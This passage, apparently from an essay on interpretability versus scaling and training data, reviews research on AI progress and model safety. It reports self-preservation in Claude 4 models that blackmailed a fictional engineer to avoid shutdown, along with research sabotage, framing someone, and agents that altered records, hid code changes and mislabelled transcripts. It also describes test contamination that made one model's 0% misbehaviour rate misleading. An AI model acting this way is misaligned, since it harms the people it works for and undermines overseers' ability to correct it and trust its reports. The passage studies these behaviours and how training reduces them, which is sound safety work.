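times a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. No published result from interpretability comes anywhere near this.

Scale explains only part of that growth. Developers also improved their data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, and AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The estimate is very uncertain; *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,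 so outsiders can't tell whether unpublished interpretability work contributed, but the public record gives no reason to think it contributed much.

### Safety gains from data and training

One of the best-documented safety improvements in a frontier company's models came from better training data. This is contrary to the expectation that interpretability should compare better with scaling on safety, since ordinary scaling gives developers so little control over a model's goals.

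Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the fictional engineer Kyle to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, some other part of training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools for taking actions. The model seemed to treat Kyle's emails as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

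They then trained Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
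| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons. Conversations in which the model advises users worked as well as 28 times as much data of the other kind, even though the model faces no temptation and takes no action in them. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and the rate rose back to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have).

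In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This is impressive work, and its main experiments don't depend on reading activations. It also shows that developers can use training experiments to understand a behaviour, in the sense of finding its cause and predicting what will change it. Anthropic did something similar after Claude's real cyberattacks, when a broader set of training tasks reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

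Kutasov and colleagues also found that ordinary training data can spoil a test, much as training on a probe can. Training on examples that closely resembled the blackmail scenario lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but didn't improve the model's results on a separate, automated audit. Anthropic had used such examples for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helps to explain its suspicious 0%. That model still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The earlier steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had pointed to the same weakness.

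The main doubt about these results concerns measurement. Most of the experiments used two models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in their pretraining data. The models might still have recognised it as a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and they list mechanistic interpretability among the ways to close such gaps. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe AI agents altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript, so eliminating blackmail in a test didn't eliminate bad behaviour by AI agents in general.

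On present evidence, data and training have done more than interpretability to improve the behaviour of released models. But nobody has run a controlled comparison in which two equal teams work on the blackmail problem and only one can look inside the model. The answer may also vary by problem. For sycophancy in OLMo 3, filtering the data barely helped, but a penalty based on activations did. Developers can also combine the two approaches by fixing a model with better examples and then using white-box tools to check whether the improvement is real, provided nobody has trained the model against those tools.

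### Does scale make models harder to understand?

If larger models are also easier to understand, developers could scale first and expect to interpret the models later. The best recent evidence on whether more capable models are easier to understand comes from models that process images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Two had learned from labelled pictures, and four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

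The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and asked them to click where the feature would be active in a new picture. Other participants described the feature in words. The clicking score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 is chance level. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

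The larger of the two label-trained models scored 86. The four foundation models, which are about as large, scored between 71 and 80, and people's descriptions of their features also agreed less with one another. Meta's DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, but people were most confident in their descriptions of its features, so a researcher who relied on a feeling of understanding would have ranked it first.

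Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, which is a stronger claim than their data support. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations with image classification and with outlining objects were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the study could have missed a real trade-off. Correlations on a third task were close to zero. The researchers also chose the features and test pictures using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which may have favoured models trained to sort pictures into categories.

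The study also isn't a direct test of scale, since the models differ mainly in how their developers trained them. Only the two label-trained models allow a comparison between sizes, and the larger one had the better clicking score. The study did find that features were much easier to understand when they responded to small, well-defined areas of a picture, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between this property and the three measures of interpretability. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was among the most capable of the six models and easier to understand than DINOv2. Developers may be able to make capable models easier to understand by training for it, but they shouldn't expect this to happen without deliberate effort.

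The evidence from language models is mixed too. In inneratom-ai's neuron counts, larger models used more neurons on each token but a smaller share of their total. The written reasoning of some of the newest models is also less revealing.

### Using AI to do the research

Scale could also help understanding indirectly, because more capable models can do some of the interpretability research. Much of this research is writing code, training probes, labelling neurons and running experiments. This work is similar to the software tasks METR uses to measure models' time horizons, which are growing tenfold a year. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote the descriptions of neurons. A large number of agents might be able to label every neuron in a frontier model, which no human team could do.

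*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability research is a good candidate for automation because software can check much of the progress. For example, Tigges and colleagues had another model test the agents' descriptions. The essay also warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective. Detecting strategic deception in a model has no such objective so far.

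METR's newer tasks suggest that this limit is real. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with the same weakness might label a million neurons correctly but fail to identify which ones should concern a safety team.

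The agents' reports also need checking. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a system that tests whether an automated study followed its plan and whether its results can be replicated and generalise to new cases. The AI agents that do this checking can also make mistakes, such as claiming that a study included an ablation when its code shows otherwise. The speaker says that automation won't advance the field much unless AI also does some of the evaluation, but that nobody yet has good tools for checking AI evaluators.

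People can estimate the error rate quite well by checking a sample of the results, but they won't find most of the errors. If agents label a million neurons and get 5% wrong, a person who checks a thousand labels will find only about 50 of the 50,000 errors. If the agents tend to misunderstand the same things as the model they are studying, the remaining errors may be concentrated where they do the most harm.

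*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests judging explanations by whether they help an expert notice when a model is wrong. In its example, a family doctor receives a prediction from a medical AI. The explanation should report what happened inside the model in terms the doctor can use, and it succeeds if it exposes a mistake, whether or not it makes the doctor trust the prediction. This is a sensible test for agents' explanations, because researchers can plant mistakes and count how many the doctors catch. But the test takes human time, so it wouldn't speed up nearly as fast as agents improve.

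### Could interpretability speed up AI too much?

The acceleration objection is that interpretability could do harm by helping companies improve their models. If understanding models makes training more efficient, companies may build dangerous systems sooner, before safety research is ready. Even people who think interpretability works can accept this objection.

What matters is the time saved on each side. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI is four years away and adequate safety methods are six years away, leaving a two-year gap. If interpretability brings the safety methods forward by 18 months and dangerous AI by about two months, the gap shrinks to eight months. If it brings dangerous AI forward by two years instead, the gap grows to two and a half years, although safety research has gone just as well as before. In general,

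change in the gap = time saved on capability − time saved on safety

and interpretability helps only if this is negative.

One reply is that interpretability research has contributed very little to capability compared with everything else driving progress. The public evidence so far supports this. But Goodfire can't rely on this reply for long, because it also predicts "a dramatically better return to scale" from intentional design and hopes models will learn from far fewer examples by using feedback in ordinary language. If those predictions come true, interpretability research will speed up capability progress substantially.

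Goodfire answers that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself. It wants to learn from existing specialised scientific models, which wouldn't require a more capable general model. It also argues that others are racing towards superintelligence anyway, so it should speed up the alignment methods that might keep pace.

The part about scientific models is persuasive, since extracting a biomarker from a model of disease does little to speed up chatbot development. The argument about other people racing is weaker, because people could use it to excuse almost any contribution to the race. Goodfire also can't control what others do with its methods. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks between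 OpenAI and Goodfire. He may have wanted it for safety, capability or both, and a technique that lets a developer choose what a model learns would serve either purpose.

Researchers could keep the most capability-relevant results private. Anthropic already does this with some research knowledge, and said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But secrecy would keep outside researchers from examining interpretability methods, which they need to do before anyone should trust those methods with safety. It also wouldn't slow down the company that keeps the secret. A narrower policy would be to publish tools for detecting problems and to be more careful with methods that make training cheaper. The two would be hard to separate, because some methods, such as Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes, both detect false claims and make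 training cheaper.
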